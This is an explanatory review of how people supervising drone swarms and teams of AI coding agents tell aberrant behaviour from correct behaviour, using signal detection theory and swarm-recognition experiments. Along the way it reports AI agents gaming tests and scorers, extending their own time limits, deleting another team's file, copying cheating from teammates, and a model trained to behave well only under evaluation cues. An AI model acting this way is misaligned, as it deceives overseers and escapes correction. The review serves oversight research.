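# Human recognition of aberrant and correct behaviour in teams of autonomous machines

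## Machine teams, their supervisors, and what counts as aberrant behaviour

A machine team is two or more autonomous robots or software agents working on a shared task. Examples include drones searching an earthquake zone and coding agents changing different parts of one program. The members choose many of their own actions, but a person usually remains responsible for the result and has to judge from a screen or a log whether the team is doing what it should within its limits. Researchers in robotics, human factors and software engineering have studied how well people make that judgement, often using different terms.

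It is still unusual for one person to supervise several aircraft. US civil rules do not let one person fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), which describes an AI system for engineering and operations work. In a programme called CODE, DARPA, the US military's research agency, demonstrated one mission commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS. The person in such an arrangement sets the goal and constraints, authorises actions and deals with exceptions, while the aircraft handle the flying.

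A supervisor is a person responsible for a machine team who can intervene but does not direct each action. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, thinking of autopilots and industrial robots, divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents and had to revise his scheme. A plan in ordinary language already served as the instruction, so the initial teaching became part of planning. Developers often left the agent running and did something else. Checking the finished work became a separate stage.

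An observer can watch a machine team or read its record, but cannot act on the team. The human subjects in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (2011) were observers. They received printed books of a team's overheard messages and had to write down what each agent or sub-team was doing.

### Two supervisors

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) presents a realistic simulation in which an operator uses a map to supervise drones searching for people. Software divides the search zone into sub-areas and assigns them to drones, and each drone sweeps its sub-area in parallel lanes. A neural network checks the camera images for people. If its confidence passes the higher of two thresholds, the drone stops and alerts the operator. If it passes only the lower one, the drone scans around the suspected object while the operator gets an alert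 that expires. The operator has to confirm every find, because detectors of this type misclassify rocks and tree limbs as people and miss real victims.

The screen shows the numbered drones, a row of small camera pictures and a column of alerts. The operator can revise the estimated chance that a sub-area holds a target, change a drone's altitude or speed, reassign it, or fly it by hand. Occasionally an intelligence message gives a reason to send a drone somewhere else.

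The other supervisor is a software developer with three coding agents working on one codebase, each in its own terminal window. One adds a feature to the interface, one fixes a server bug and one writes tests. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers for *ParallelPilot*, and eight of them usually ran three agents. Rather than try to read everything, the developers watched for a spinner that had stopped, skimmed logs or asked for summaries. One described catching up from written notes while "not looking at code". Four signals usually made them step in: a finished session, a request for clarification, an error, and an unexpected delay, such as a deployment that should take two or three minutes and is still running after ten. They said they regularly missed the errors and the requests, so an agent could sit idle waiting for an answer.

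The summaries condense the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Traces get long quickly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

### Swarms

A swarm is a large machine team whose group behaviour emerges from each robot following local rules about its neighbours, so neither of those teams is a swarm. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) gives nearly the same definition, but usage varies a good deal. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, point out that one common definition, a multi-agent system that cooperates on a group task, would include a basketball team.

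Vega and Nowzari argue that nobody can identify a swarm from its movements alone. Their example is six evenly spaced objects moving around a circle at constant speed. The objects might be parts of one rigid thing, like the ducks on a merry-go-round, or separate things carried along by the same outside force. They might be robots with a single crude sensor, each turning one way when it detects another robot ahead and the other way when it does not. Or each might run a controller designed to produce a circle around a chosen point. Vega and Nowzari would call only the robots with the crude sensor a swarm, but the tracks are identical in all four cases, so an observer needs other information to tell which case it is.

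Vega and Nowzari also don't count any group with a designated leader as a swarm. Most experimenters are less strict. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), for example, lists controlling leader robots as one of the ordinary ways an operator can influence a swarm.

### Correct by what standard

Behaviour is aberrant if it departs from the given task or breaks a given constraint, whatever the cause. A drone that hovers over one spot for ten minutes is behaving correctly if its task is to watch a bridge, but not if its task is to search a forest. Judging a team's behaviour therefore requires knowing both what the team did and what it was asked to do.

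Some developers write the second piece down. Park and colleagues quote one who draws up a "change contract" before prompting an agent, listing the files it may alter, the expected behaviour and what it must leave alone. Another developer treats any work outside the plan as a problem, "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own".

An action can also advance a team's task while breaking a constraint. Passi and Singh describe tests of the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment faster.

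Their own fieldwork, in a computational biology laboratory, includes a harder case. The researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group mean, so the answer fell within tolerance and the benchmark marked it correct. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. The run was aberrant if the laboratory's norm was part of the task, and the researchers held that it was. Someone who cared only about the number could have disagreed. Instructions rarely spell out every norm, and some disputes about whether an agent misbehaved are really disputes about what the task included.

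The same laboratory also worries about unambiguous errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible. An error that leaves the output looking normal and triggers no visible failure is a silent defect.

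### One robot leaves its lane

Suppose a search robot leaves its lane and crosses the next one. The observer sees a bent line on a map, and at least four explanations fit it.

The robot may have a fault. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated two-wheeled robots whose motors and sensors wear out gradually, as real ones do when dust collects on them. Such a robot turns at a rate equal to the difference between its wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. If the wheels are 16 centimetres apart and the robot is driving at its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, a left wheel that loses a quarter of its speed makes the robot turn left at about 20 degrees per second, unless something corrects it.

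An attacker can take control of a robot without visibly changing its behaviour. In *Resilient robot teams*, Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore (2022) list cyberattacks, along with faults and bad weather, among the disruptions a robot team must survive. They describe a scheme in which robots exchange cryptographic proofs of their integrity before cooperating, which can expose a compromised robot even when it behaves normally.

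A machine that behaves unexpectedly may be making a sensible detour. In Barr and colleagues' simulation, a drone interrupts its sweep to look again at anything that passes the lower confidence threshold. Bossens and colleagues note that a robot that behaves unlike its neighbours may simply have met an obstacle or slippery ground.

The robot may also be following an instruction that the person watching the map has not seen. For example, the operator may have sent it to another sub-area because of an intelligence message that the observer also did not see.

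A machine's path can bend in the same way for different reasons. The behaviour is aberrant if the machine has a worn wheel or has been hijacked, but correct if it is taking a second look at something or has been reassigned, provided the new path crosses nothing off limits.

### Four judgements

"Noticing a problem" usually refers to several tasks. A supervisor has to recognise what the team is doing, detect whether anything is wrong, diagnose the cause, and decide whether to step in. They can get one of these right and the next one wrong. For example, a supervisor may see at once that a straying robot is in trouble, but wrongly blame a motor and send a technician to a machine that an attacker controls.

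Engineers who build automatic monitors routinely separate most of these steps. O'Keeffe describes the simplest form of detection as determining whether a fault exists anywhere in the swarm. Diagnosis identifies the robot and the faulty sensor or actuator, and recovery follows. Some methods stop before identifying a cause. The algorithm in *Range-based Multi-Robot Integrity Monitoring Against Cyberattacks and Faults* (2024), for example, detects "rogue or faulty" robots as a single class.

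Studies of people more often fail to separate the steps, usually because an intervention is easier to record than a thought. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018), the supervisor watched robots cross a screen with obstacles on it and had to remove any that the robots had failed to detect, judging only from the robots' motion. The researchers counted needless interventions as false positives. But a person may remove an obstacle out of caution, even while thinking that the robot has probably detected it.

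A person's inaction is just as hard to interpret. Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, let people change a swarm's heading once after part of it had failed, and timed how long they waited to do so. The researchers interpreted a long wait as a possible sign of trust. The participant may have been deliberately leaving the swarm alone, which swarm researchers call "neglect benevolence", but a confused participant might have waited just as long.

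Situation awareness, a related idea from human factors, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used it to test pilots who supervised up to 15 simulated drones. Good situation awareness helps with all four judgements, but a person with a high score may still fail to identify a hijack or to intervene at the right time.

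### Watching and operating

Observational knowledge is what a person learns about a system by watching it or reading its record. Someone who watches the search map for an afternoon may work out that drones tend to circle before an alert appears. Experiential knowledge is what a person learns by operating the system, intervening and dealing with the results. One developer in the interviews by Long and colleagues let several agents do overlapping work in the same repository and found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

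Studies use different terms for this distinction, and the terms do not match exactly. Hamdan and colleagues call the two roles "spectator" and "collaborator". Xu and colleagues separate supervising a fleet from controlling one drone directly, which is a distinction between activities more than between kinds of knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes operators who change from active participants into "passive information processors" as automation takes over, and so lose track of the situation they are supposed to rescue. Supervisors can become passive in this way without changing jobs. A developer who approves every request without reading it can still intervene, but is learning little more than an observer would.

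People who operate a system also watch it, and they often have a stake in the outcome. In the earlier experiment that Hamdan and colleagues wanted to improve on, spectators watched recordings, and their pay did not depend on the swarm's success. Collaborators could steer the swarm and earned ten cents for every target it found. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from the steering or from the money.

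### Four outcomes, and who knows the true answer

A supervisor's judgement of whether behaviour is aberrant has four possible outcomes, whose names come from signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who oversee AI.

| | Supervisor judges it aberrant | Supervisor judges it correct |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is aberrant | Hit: flags the robot with the worn wheel | Miss: takes the worn wheel for a detour |
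| Behaviour is correct | False alarm: flags a robot that is taking a second look at a suspected victim | Correct rejection: recognises the second look as part of the search |

The table covers only detection. A supervisor can score a hit without finding the right cause or doing anything useful next, so Langer and colleagues treat effective oversight as reliable detection plus effective intervention. How often each outcome occurs depends on how well the supervisor can tell aberrant from correct behaviour, how readily they raise an alarm, and the base rate, which is the proportion of all the cases they see that are aberrant.

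Filling in all four cells requires somebody who knows the true answer. In the swarm experiments, the experimenter knows it, having caused a degradation in which some of the robots stop following the group's rules. Hamdan and colleagues degraded between 5 and 50 per cent of 256 robots one minute into each trial, so they knew exactly what had gone wrong and when. A panel on the screen also told participants that a degradation had occurred, so the experiment provides evidence about how people respond to a degradation but little about whether they notice one. Field reports, by contrast, mostly contain the failures that somebody caught. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a record of a person and several agents running experiments together, breaks down the corrections by who caught the error. That count cannot include errors that everyone overlooked, so no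 one can calculate a hit rate from it. The Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed are more selective still, because they include only episodes that a developer thought worth posting about.

The correct answers used in laboratory studies also have weaknesses. In the fruit fly case, the agent passed when judged against the benchmark's reference value. O'Keeffe notes that experimenters who study robot faults have mostly injected them suddenly into a few machines while the rest run perfectly. In a working swarm, every robot wears at its own pace, and somebody has to decide how slow a wheel must be to count as faulty.

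## What can be inferred from behaviour alone: the theory

The hit rate is the share of aberrant cases that an observer calls aberrant, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct cases they call aberrant. Neither rate means much alone, since someone who calls every case aberrant has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory uses both rates to measure an observer's skill separately from their readiness to raise an alarm.

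### Sensitivity and bias

In this theory, each case leaves the observer with an impression somewhere on a scale from ordinary to suspicious. Some correct behaviour looks more suspicious than some aberrant behaviour, so the two sets of impressions overlap. The observer picks a threshold and calls everything above it aberrant. In the simplest version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies to people working with automated classifiers, both sets of impressions form bell curves of the same width. The observer's sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations.

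Nobody can see the curves, but the two rates are enough to calculate the distance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84.

If an observer has 80 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms, the threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the "correct" curve, since 20 per cent of correct cases fall above it. It is also 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of the "aberrant" curve, since 80 per cent of aberrant cases fall above it. The distance between the centres, d′, is therefore about 1.68 standard deviations. An observer who is only guessing has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so d′ is zero.

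The criterion c measures the position of the threshold and equals −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. It is zero for this observer, whose threshold is exactly midway between the curves. An observer with a positive c needs more evidence before saying "aberrant", and one with a negative c needs less. Two people can have the same d′ but very different criteria. One might catch half of the aberrant cases with 5 per cent false alarms, while the other catches 95 per cent with 48 per cent false alarms.

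*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models, not people, are the overseers, explains that an overseer's accuracy can change because it distinguishes good work from bad more clearly or because it has become more suspicious of everything. A single accuracy score does not show which. The difference matters in practice because a drone supervisor with low sensitivity may need a better display or more training, while one with a badly placed threshold may only need different instructions.

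Small experiments make both measures unstable. If a participant catches all five planted faults, the hit rate is 100 per cent and z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, recommends a standard correction of adding half a hit and dividing by one more than the number of faults. Five out of five then becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent. The assumption of equal widths is also doubtful for machine teams. There are usually more ways to go wrong than to go right, so impressions of aberrant behaviour may well be more spread out. If they are, d′ calculated from one pair of rates will shift somewhat with the observer's threshold.

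### What an alarm is worth

A supervisor who has just heard an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right, and the hit rate does not answer that. Bayes' rule does, by bringing in the base rate:

share of alarms that are right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

The base rate varies widely between software agents. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish the job. One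 agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a large file that another team was still using. The same models may cheat more or less often in ordinary use than in these test scenarios.

Suppose the observer with 80 per cent hits and 20 per cent false alarms reviews 1,000 runs at the lowest cheating rate. The observer flags about six of the eight runs that involve cheating and about 198 of the 992 honest runs, so only about 3 per cent of the alarms are right. At the highest rate, an observer with the same skill flags 502 of the 628 runs that involve cheating and 74 of the 372 honest runs, so about 87 per cent of the alarms are right.

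Moving the threshold changes these figures, but much less than the base rate does. All three observers below have a d′ of 1.68.

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | Alarms that are right, base rate 0.8% | Alarms that are right, base rate 62.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to say "aberrant" | 50% | 5% | 8% | 95% |
| Threshold midway | 80% | 20% | 3% | 87% |
| Quick to say "aberrant" | 95% | 48% | 2% | 77% |

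The base rate of cheating also affects how far a run can be trusted when the observer does not flag it. Of the runs that the midway observer passes, only about 0.2 per cent involve cheating at the lowest base rate, compared with 30 per cent at the highest. Overall accuracy does not show these differences. At a base rate of 0.8 per cent, a supervisor who never flags anything is right 99.2 per cent of the time.

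Supervisors rarely know the base rate precisely. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Depending on where the true rate lies in that interval, between about 5 and about 25 per cent of the midway observer's alarms would be correct. Measured rates can also be too low. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances.

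In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the base rate of faults. If half of the trials in a swarm experiment contain faulty robots, 80 per cent of the midway observer's alarms will be right. If the same person, with the same skill, monitored a fleet that seldom fails, most of their alarms would be false.

The best place for the threshold depends on the base rate and on what each outcome costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule. An observer should say "aberrant" when the evidence is at least β* times as probable under aberrant behaviour as under correct behaviour, where

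β* = (share correct ÷ share aberrant) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 0.8 per cent, the first fraction is 124. If the second fraction is 1, so that both kinds of error matter equally, an observer with a d′ of 1.68 should let about 98 per cent of the aberrant runs pass, because catching more would mean flagging too many correct runs. The midway threshold is right only if catching an aberrant run rather than missing it matters 124 times as much as passing a correct run rather than flagging it. That ratio may be reasonable for an agent that could delete a customer's database, but it probably isn't for one that formats spreadsheets.

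The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the supervisor does next. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts cancelling work that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends raising the matter with the person whose decision it is. Asking does less harm than cancelling, so a supervisor who can ask a question can set a lower threshold for intervening than one who can only stop the work.

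### Fifty agents at once

Someone who supervises a team judges each agent in it, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the size of the team. If all 50 agents in a team are behaving correctly, and the supervisor has an independent 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98^50). For a developer with three agents, it is about 6 per cent.

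An observer with a d′ of 1.68 who sets a threshold strict enough to keep the false-alarm rate at 2 per cent catches only about 36 per cent of aberrant agents. To bring the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the team down to 5 per cent, the observer could allow only about one false alarm per thousand judgements, and would then catch about 8 per cent of aberrant agents. Without better sensitivity, a supervisor of a large team has to accept frequent false alarms or miss most of the aberrant agents.

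Judgements about teammates are seldom fully independent. A gust of wind can push every drone out of its lane, and a supervisor who has misread the instructions may misjudge all 50 agents in the same way. Each check of the team still produces one false alarm on average, but the alarms come in clumps. In the extreme case, where the 50 judgements always agree, 98 per cent of checks produce no false alarm and the other 2 per cent produce 50.

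Aberrant behaviour can cluster too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 software agents, many of which could see what their teammates had submitted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. At these rates, an alarm from the midway observer has about an 8 per cent chance of being right if the flagged agent has no cheating neighbour, and about a 76 per cent chance if it has one. A supervisor who has confirmed one case should therefore take the next alarm nearby much more seriously, even if the evidence is no stronger.

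### When the visible behaviour is the same

d′ depends as much on what there is to see as on the observer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues reach the person in time from whether the person notices them. Training may help the person notice cues, but not if the cues never appear.

This can be made exact with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed behaviour under an aberrant policy divided by its probability under a correct one. A policy is whatever determines the machine's actions in each situation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the policy is aberrant after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. An alarm from the midway observer has a ratio of 80 to 20, or 4. If both policies would produce the same visible behaviour, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

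Suppose a search drone is instructed to fly home as soon as its battery falls below 20 per cent. Under the correct policy it does so, but under an aberrant policy, perhaps caused by a programming mistake, it finishes its lane first and risks coming down on a road. An observer initially believes there is a 10 per cent chance of the aberrant policy, then watches 1,000 flights, all of which end with the battery above 30 per cent. The two policies produce identical flights under those conditions, so each flight has a likelihood ratio of 1. The combined ratio for all 1,000 flights is therefore also 1, and the observer should still believe there is a 10 per cent chance of the aberrant policy.

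If the battery ran low on one flight in a hundred and the observer could see what happened, the chance that the aberrant policy was in use would fall to about 4 per cent after 100 flights with no violation, and to about 0.5 per cent after 300. More watching helps only if a situation that would reveal the policy can arise where the observer is looking.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this point for tests of language models. Two hypotheses about a model are behaviourally equivalent under a test if they assign the same probability to every set of results the test could produce. No decision rule based only on those results can tell the two hypotheses apart, although they may differ completely outside the test. A test can still catch violations within its range and rule out every policy that would have behaved differently there.

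An operator can get around the battery problem by sending the drone up with a nearly flat battery and seeing what it does, which an observer cannot do. This is a reason in principle to expect people to learn more by operating a system than by watching it. The test works only if the machine behaves in the staged situation as it would in a real one, and Santos-Grueiro's main concern is with models that do not. To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly under those signals but behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same intent less directly. Ordinary training can therefore produce this kind of conditional behaviour, but the demonstration does not estimate how common it is in models that nobody has deliberately trained this way.

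Besides observing outward behaviour, most supervisors can often inspect code, settings or sensor logs. Two policies that produce identical flights may look quite different in a configuration file. Such inspections can also expose silent defects.

### The convoy

An observer who does not know exactly what each machine should be doing can still compare the machines with one another. Kaminka and Tambe, in *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, call this socially attentive monitoring, which means checking whether agents keep the relationship they are supposed to have. Goal-attentive monitoring means checking each agent against its task. For a convoy of cars, this requires knowing the destination and whether each car's route leads there, whereas an observer monitoring the relationship only has to notice that the cars are driving in different directions.

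The idea came from failures in a military training simulation. Three automated helicopter pilots were to fly to a waypoint, where the two attackers would land while the scout went ahead. One attacker's sensor failed to register the waypoint, so that attacker flew on with the scout. It was acting correctly given its sensor data, and a check of its individual task found nothing wrong. The failure was apparent only from comparing the two attackers, because one had landed and the other had not.

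Kaminka and Tambe (2011) report in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* that human observers usually noticed such failures quickly, even when they did not know what the new plan was. This observation is promising but informal. The paper does not give the number of observers, misses or false alarms, and the people who watched these simulations may well have known the system better than most supervisors would.

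The observer has to know which relationship between the machines to expect. Helicopters in formation should keep their relative speeds and positions. When the same helicopters attack from behind a hill, they are sometimes supposed to pop up one at a time, in which case two appearing together is a mistake.

Ambiguous behaviour makes even the comparison difficult. Kaminka and Tambe examined all eight combinations of the three pilots seeing or missing the waypoint. In six of them the team splits, with some members following the old plan and some the new one. An attacker cannot always detect the split, because a scout flying forward looks the same whether it is scouting ahead or has missed the waypoint. When the attacker's monitoring software chose the interpretation with the most agreement among teammates, it found four of the six splits and raised no false alarms. When it chose the one with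 the most disagreement, it found all six but raised false alarms in the other two cases.

Changing the rule only moved the threshold, trading misses against false alarms. From the scout's position, however, the software found all six splits with no false alarms, using the same rule that had missed two from the attacker's position. The scout can tell which plan the attackers are following because they land under the new plan and keep flying under the old one. A human supervisor with limited attention might also do better by watching the team members whose actions change most when the plan changes.

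In one of the two combinations without a split, all three pilots miss the waypoint and fly on together. Kaminka and Tambe correctly report no social failure, since the pilots still agree, but the mission has gone wrong. The same problem arises when every car in a convoy takes the same wrong turning. The cars keep their spacing and share a heading, as they would on the right road, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for an observer who checks only the relationship between them. The observer has to know the destination to detect the error. Social monitoring therefore cannot replace goal monitoring, and Kaminka and Tambe present it as a complement.

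Shared errors are especially likely when agents copy each other. In Vaid's experiments, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted went on to cheat. An observer who looked for the odd one out in such a team would probably pick an honest agent.

### Correct behaviour that looks wrong

Machines can also alarm an observer by doing the right thing for a reason the observer cannot see. Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, describe this happening while they were developing autonomous agents at the research institute SRI International. When an agent suddenly turned away from its destination, their first thought was nearly always that something had broken, even though they had built the agents themselves. When they looked further, they would find that it had reacted to an unexpected event or diverted to a more urgent task. A display of each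 agent's current plan helped somewhat, but they doubted that it would suit ordinary users.

Surprise is a reasonable cue, because behaviour that is improbable under a correct policy is some evidence of an aberrant one. But an observer who reasons correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion if they misjudge how often healthy machines behave that way. Suppose that one drone in a hundred is faulty and that half of the faulty ones change course abruptly. An observer who believes that only 1 per cent of healthy drones do so will calculate a likelihood ratio of 50, and a 34 per cent chance that a drone that has just turned abruptly is faulty. If 20 per cent of healthy drones actually turn abruptly, because they keep receiving urgent tasks, the ratio is 2.5 and the chance is about 2 per cent.

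Gervasio and colleagues list seven situations in which this is likely to happen. The agent may depart from its past behaviour, respond to a rare situation, have information that the person lacks, override a preference, choose between equally good options, change its plan, or take an indirect route. They propose that agents recognise these situations and explain themselves before the person becomes alarmed. For example, a firefighting drone might announce that it is diverting to a fire that is growing faster than expected. An early message also gives the supervisor time to send a different drone.

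Their evidence for this is slight. Four people looked at snapshots of a simulated firefighting and rescue mission, with and without pop-up explanations, and tried to understand what the drones were doing. All four found the explanations useful, but the researchers did not report whether the explanations made anyone better at telling correct behaviour from aberrant behaviour. An explanation that makes every detour sound sensible would reduce both hits and false alarms, leaving d′ unchanged. To raise d′, the explanation has to be one that a faulty or hijacked drone would be less likely to give, or one that the supervisor can check, for instance by looking for the fire.

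An explanation can also be true without making the behaviour correct. In one of Gervasio and colleagues' sample messages, a drone explains that it is entering a no-fly zone to avoid dangerously high winds. They treat the no-fly zone as a preference that an agent may override for a good reason. If the supervisor meant it as a constraint, the drone's behaviour is aberrant and raising an alarm counts as a hit.

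## Experiments on recognising what a swarm is doing

The explanations that Gervasio and colleagues proposed would be hard to get from a swarm. Each robot responds only to its neighbours, so none has a description of what the group is doing, and a supervisor has to work it out from the robots' movement. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) tested how well people can do this for three standard behaviours, rendezvous (gathering), flocking (travelling together) and dispersion (spreading out).

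### Three behaviours from local rules

In Walker's simulator, each robot calculates its next move 60 times a second by adding as many as three vectors. One points away from robots that are too close, one towards the middle of the robot's neighbours, and one in the direction those neighbours are heading. The behaviours differ in which vectors the robots use and how close another robot has to be to affect them.

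In rendezvous, a robot finds every neighbour within 2 metres, calculates the smallest rectangle that contains them and moves towards its centre. It also moves away from any robot closer than half a metre. The group contracts without a preset meeting point because each robot keeps moving towards the middle of those around it.

Dispersion uses repulsion alone. Each robot moves away from all the others within 2 metres, so the group expands until neighbours are about that far apart.

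Flocking uses all three arrows. A robot moves away from others within 1.5 metres, moves towards the average position of its neighbours and turns to match their average heading. Some robots are leaders and take their heading from the operator, though in the recognition study the simulator chose it at random. Robots near a leader copy its heading, others copy them, and eventually the group moves in one direction.

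### Picking a pattern out of the noise

Walker recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them 24 videos of 2,048 simulated robots. Each behaviour appeared in six videos, and all the robots moved at random in the other six. Each video lasted 20 seconds, but participants could answer sooner. They observed the robots but could not influence them.

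Even in the videos that showed a behaviour, at least half of the robots ignored their neighbours and moved at random. Walker calls the share of such robots the noise level. Each participant first saw each behaviour at 50 per cent noise. After a correct answer, the noise in the next video of that behaviour rose halfway to 100 per cent, so a participant who made no mistakes saw it at 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75, 96.9 and 98.4 per cent. At the last level, only 32 of the 2,048 robots were following the rules. After a wrong answer, the noise fell halfway to 50 per cent, for example from 93.75 to 71.9 per cent.

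On average, participants could still recognise a behaviour at noise levels of up to 85.38 per cent. At that level, about 300 robots are following the rules and about 1,750 are not. Participants recognised rendezvous through more noise than either flocking or dispersion, which did not differ reliably from each other. Many said they let their eyes go out of focus and waited for a pattern to appear in the whole picture.

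People who watched for longer before answering recognised flocking through more noise, and viewing time accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation between participants. There was no such relationship for dispersion, and the one for rendezvous fell just short of statistical significance. Walker attributes this to the time a flock needs to align in one direction, whereas robots that are gathering or spreading out do so from the start. Participants chose their own viewing times, so the result could instead reflect how careful they were, although more careful people should also have done better on dispersion.

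### What the threshold measures

The figure of 85 per cent is less reliable than it looks because participants could guess. A participant who always recognises flocking at up to 80 per cent noise, and above that picks one of the three behaviours at random, would answer correctly at 50 and 75 per cent and have to guess at 87.5. If that guess is wrong, the noise drops to 68.75 per cent, which the participant recognises, and then rises to 84.4, which requires another guess. If at least one of the two guesses is right, which has a 56 per cent chance, the recorded maximum would be between 84 and 98 per cent, although the true limit is 80. If both are wrong, it would be 75 per cent.

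Guessing habits also affect recognition scores, since a participant who says "rendezvous" whenever in doubt will appear to be good at recognising it. Walker does not break down the wrong answers, so it is hard to say how much of the advantage of rendezvous comes from such habits.

Walker also makes a slip in the scoring by treating the noise level of a participant's last correct answer as the highest level at which they succeeded. For example, someone who succeeds at 87.5 per cent, fails at 93.75, succeeds at 71.9 and then fails at 85.9 has a last success of 71.9 per cent but a highest success of 87.5.

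*Motion perception of biological swarms* (Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) controlled better for guessing. The researchers turned recordings of 256 schooling fish into moving dots. Participants memorised one clip and then picked it out from two, at eight fixed levels of noise. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct. The threshold, defined as the noise level at which people were right 75 per cent of the time, was 93 per cent for the fish. It fell to 82 per cent when the researchers destroyed the group's pattern by shifting each dot at random without changing its path or speed. People were therefore using the arrangement of the fish as well as their individual movements.

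The 93 per cent is not directly comparable with Walker's 85 per cent, because the tasks differ and the noise dots in the fish experiment moved much more slowly than the average fish, which probably made them easier to ignore. Both experiments still support the broad conclusion that people can pick out collective motion when most of what they see is irrelevant.

People can apparently also recognise what a swarm is doing from ground level. *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems* (Capelli, Santos and Sabattini, 2024) used virtual reality to place people in the same space as the robots. Participants could tell whether a group was converging on a point, holding a formation or spreading out to cover an area.

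### When there was no behaviour to recognise

Walker's most worrying result for a supervisor is that participants correctly identified random motion less often than any of the three behaviours. In the six videos in which every robot moved at random, they tended to see organisation that was not there.

If a swarm that should be flocking has lost all coordination, a supervisor who still sees a flock has missed the failure. The supervisor may also feel quite sure that the swarm is flocking, having recognised real flocks through heavy noise before.

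The comparison is not entirely even. After a participant made a mistake on a behaviour, the next video of it was easier, which raised the number of correct answers, but the videos of pure noise never got easier. Also, 18 of the 24 videos contained a behaviour, often a barely visible one, so an unsure participant had good reason to name one. However, a supervisor who expects the swarm to be working most of the time is in a similar position. Walker gives no percentages for the pure-noise videos, so the size of the problem is unknown.

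### Predicting where the swarm will be

In Walker's second experiment, 26 people watched 256 robots for 30 seconds at a time and drew on a touch screen the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end. They could redraw it as often as they liked. Walker scored each drawing by dividing the area shared by the predicted and actual outlines by the total area they covered together. If each outline covers 100 square metres and they share 50, the score is 50 ÷ 150, or 33 per cent. A drawing scores lower if it is in the wrong place, too large or too small.

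Accuracy averaged 65.8 per cent for dispersion, 43.1 per cent for rendezvous and 40.0 per cent for flocking. Rendezvous had been the easiest behaviour to recognise, and Walker had expected it to be the easiest to predict.

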